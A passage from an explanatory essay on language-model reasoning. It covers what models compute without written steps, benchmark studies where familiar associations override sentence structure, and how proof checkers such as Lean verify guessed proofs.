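| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without a mistake. Sudoku and KenKen remain hard, perhaps because solving them often requires trying a value and backtracking after a contradiction, as a SAT solver does, while a chain of look-ups only goes forwards. Chess puzzles also involve search, but a familiar pattern often suggests the right move, as Simon observed of human experts.

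Models can even do better when the prompt includes extra tokens that give no information about the problem. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt improved Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The gain presumably comes from the extra computation the model can do while processing the numbers. A model can therefore do a good deal of computation to reach an answer without showing any reasoning.

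It is harder to say how much thinking Astra can do without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates how long a person would need for a task that Astra has an even chance of getting right this way. The main estimate from the short-answer tasks is 150 minutes, but it drops to 19 minutes when the analysis adds ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumes that Astra would fail them all. A commenter objected that there was no good reason to assume this. Scores on particular tasks are much better evidence than either figure.

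### When the familiar answer is wrong

Researchers need cases where the structure of a question and its usual associations lead to different answers to find out which one a model follows, as in the experiments on human belief bias. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". The first event is unlikely but possible, while the second is impossible even though brakes have more to do with cars than explorers do.

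The researchers tested 35 base models, which have only learned to predict text, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. When the impossible sentence had the related word and the possible one didn't, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, in both English and Mandarin, so none did better than chance. The researchers also tested ten sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. None did better than chance on this comparison at any stage of training, and the larger ones, if anything, got worse with more training.

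This is good evidence that relatedness strongly affects models' predictions. It is weaker evidence about how a model would answer if asked whether a brake can issue a ticket, since a sentence can be probable as text without being true. The experiment compared only probabilities, so the models could not reason in writing. Even the largest Pythia model is small by current standards, and the result may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

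*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) presents a dataset of 360 sentences and 9,720 questions about who did what and what it led to. Each sentence has at least one clause inside another, from one inner clause at level 1 to six at level 6. Some sentences are plausible, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and others have the same grammar but are implausible, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

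Without written reasoning, the average accuracies of DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 80% at level 1 to between 24% and 52% at level 6. Plausibility made little difference at levels 1 and 2, but at higher levels the models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, by a growing margin. We would expect this if the models rely on associations when the grammar becomes too hard to follow.

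The effect of plausibility depended on the question. For "What did X do?", accuracy was 78.8% on plausible sentences and 51.2% on implausible ones. For "What is the consequence of X's involvement?", accuracy was lower on plausible sentences (14.8%) than on implausible ones (20.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues think that familiar events led the models to give a likely outcome instead of tracing the one in the sentence. That would make sense, but accuracy on these questions was so low either way that the reversal is less convincing than the effect on simple questions.

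The paired sentences also differ in more than plausibility. The implausible ones often have clumsy verbs, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted", which may make them harder to process or to repeat in an answer. The researchers corrected the automatic marking by hand for the whole plausible set, but this affected only about 1% of the answers, too few to explain the 28-point gap.

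They also tested versions of the three models that reason in writing. At level 6, Claude's accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions | Plausible, no written reasoning | Implausible, no written reasoning | Plausible, with written reasoning | Implausible, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: who did what | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Medium: counting and nested references | 55.7% | 57.4% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
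| Hard: causes and consequences | 18.0% | 15.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

Written reasoning shrank the gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3 on easy questions. But on medium questions, where there had been almost no gap, it created one of 13 points. At level 1, it lowered Claude's accuracy on medium questions about implausible sentences from 95.0% to 82.5%. Both Claude and DeepSeek sometimes counted the people or things in a sentence correctly, then rejected the right answer after further reasoning. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so written reasoning did not make them less dependent on familiarity overall.

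A model can also use extra reasoning steps to justify an association. In one case, Gemini's written reasoning chose the verb "cycled" for a bicycle because it made sense, although the sentence's grammar paired the bicycle with "orbited".

Newer models make similar mistakes about everyday life. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models say "walk", because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be there too.

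To build more questions like this, Hu and colleagues started from a large collection of human word associations, similar to the lists that KAT players produced. They used GPT to turn these associations into 500 short scenarios, each with two options, where the option that fits the association breaks a constraint. In one, a lighting operator is running a live show and someone needs to tell her where a spare cable is. Tapping her on the shoulder is the natural way to pass on a message, but it would interrupt her work, and a text to her headset wouldn't. DeepSeek V3.2 chose wrongly in 36.4% of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2%, GPT-5.2 in 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 3.6%. At least one of the four models was wrong in 211 scenarios.

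Hu and colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning on these questions, so it is unclear how many errors more thinking would have prevented. They did vary it on another 2,925 questions, each of which describes a scientist and names two candidates. The description fits both except for one decisive fact, such as that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The error rates were:

| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
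|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Under the guess-or-deduce rule, extra reasoning is worthwhile when the loss from a mistake exceeds $c/(s-r)$. This threshold is about 6 times the cost of the extra reasoning for Claude and about 66 times for GPT-5.2. For Gemini, $s$ was slightly below $r$, so on these figures extra reasoning is never worthwhile. Gemini's scores may be unusually good because it helped write the questions.

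The errors were not all due to ignorance. Hu and colleagues asked each model separately about the decisive fact for each candidate. Claude, with less reasoning, answered both questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were yes-or-no. However, when the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings made no mistakes, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. Claude seems to resemble Elga and Rayo's crossword solver, who knows the word "dreamt" but can't recall it when he needs it.

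Hu and colleagues explain such mistakes by how often a model has met each line of thought in training. Suppose a prompt could lead a model along a familiar path to the wrong answer or a rarer path to the right one. In their model, the details of the prompt can make any path more or less likely by at most some factor $B$. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{familiar path})}{P(\text{right path})} \ge \frac{1}{B^2} \times \frac{\text{frequency of the familiar path}}{\text{frequency of the right path}}.$$

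If the familiar path was 1,000 times as common in training and $B$ is 10, the model is at least 10 times as likely to take the familiar path, even though the prompt rules out that path's answer.

Hu and colleagues could not measure these frequencies because they had no access to the companies' training data. They tested the simpler idea that models just prefer famous names, but in all eight settings the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. If frequency is the cause, it must be the frequency of particular connections, such as that between a scientist and a prize. Nobody has yet shown that this frequency predicts which questions a model will get wrong.

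### Guessing a proof and checking it

A model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to which of its quick answers are wrong. Hu and colleagues tested ways to detect a small Llama model's wrong answers to the scientist questions. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, methods based on uncertainty would pick out the wrong one only 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that checked each answer against complete profiles of both scientists would do so 98.7% of the time.

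In mathematics, such a check can be almost perfect. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check whether the rules allow each step. The check doesn't depend on why someone thought of the step.

Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one, because the checker follows one path while the search has to choose among many. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with 100 possible moves at each. A blind search might have to try $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ sequences, but the checker examines only 20 steps. If a learned sense of which moves look promising narrows each choice to two, one of them correct, about a million sequences remain ($2^{20}$). When that sense is wrong, the search may fail to find a proof, but the checker will still reject any invalid one.

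In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model suggests the next steps of a proof, a search program explores the most promising ones, and Lean checks them. After people translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five human contestants solved. Some of its solutions took up to three days.

AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements, and each proof or disproof that Lean accepted made similar steps more likely later. This partly avoids Christiano's objection that a trainer can correct only answers simple enough to check. Nobody has to know in advance whether a hard statement is true, because Lean can check a proof that no person could have found. But AlphaProof learns nothing about a statement's truth from an attempt that finds neither a proof nor a disproof.

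The same division of labour now produces new mathematics. The October 2026 announcement in which OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis also includes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how tightly waves can concentrate. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a space a needle can turn around in, in every dimension. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. AlphaProof uses Lean throughout its search, whereas here the formal check came after the discovery. In both cases, the reasons for believing the theorem are in the proof and don't depend on how the idea arose.

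A proposer can therefore be useful even if it is usually wrong. If each attempt takes effort $g$ to produce and $v$ to check, and a fraction $p$ of independent attempts succeed, the average effort per proof is

$$\frac{g+v}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, it takes about a hundred attempts to find a proof. An islander whose guesses about bread were right 1% of the time should ignore them, because she would have to act on each guess before knowing whether it was right. A system with a proof checker wastes only the effort of making and checking each wrong guess. Association replaces the search for a proof, but the checked deduction still justifies the conclusion.

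But the checker can only confirm the statement as written, which may not be what the writer meant. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose the shopkeeper needs 2,000 rolls and wants to know whether she has enough, so she asks for a proof that the number she has minus the number she needs is at least 0. If the statement uses natural numbers, Lean will accept a correct proof of it even if she has only one box of 47, because 47 − 2,000 counts as 0.

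If the assumptions in a formal statement contradict each other by mistake, anything can be proved from them, including the desired theorem. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions carefully, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

Nor can Lean tell whether assumptions about the world, such as the three ferry statements, are true.

Some other questions have answers that are easy to check. If someone guesses that 37 is a factor of 1591, a single division shows whether the guess is right. A programmer can run a suggested program on test cases, although passing them doesn't rule out rare failures, as with the stored cases in Learning to Reason. But no program can prove that the lighting operator would prefer a text, or prove the answers to most other everyday questions.

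For those questions, a person or another model may have to check the answers, and a poor proposer then becomes dangerous because even a checker that rarely errs can accept many wrong answers. Suppose that 1% of the proposed answers are right, and that the checker accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so almost half of the answers it accepts are wrong.
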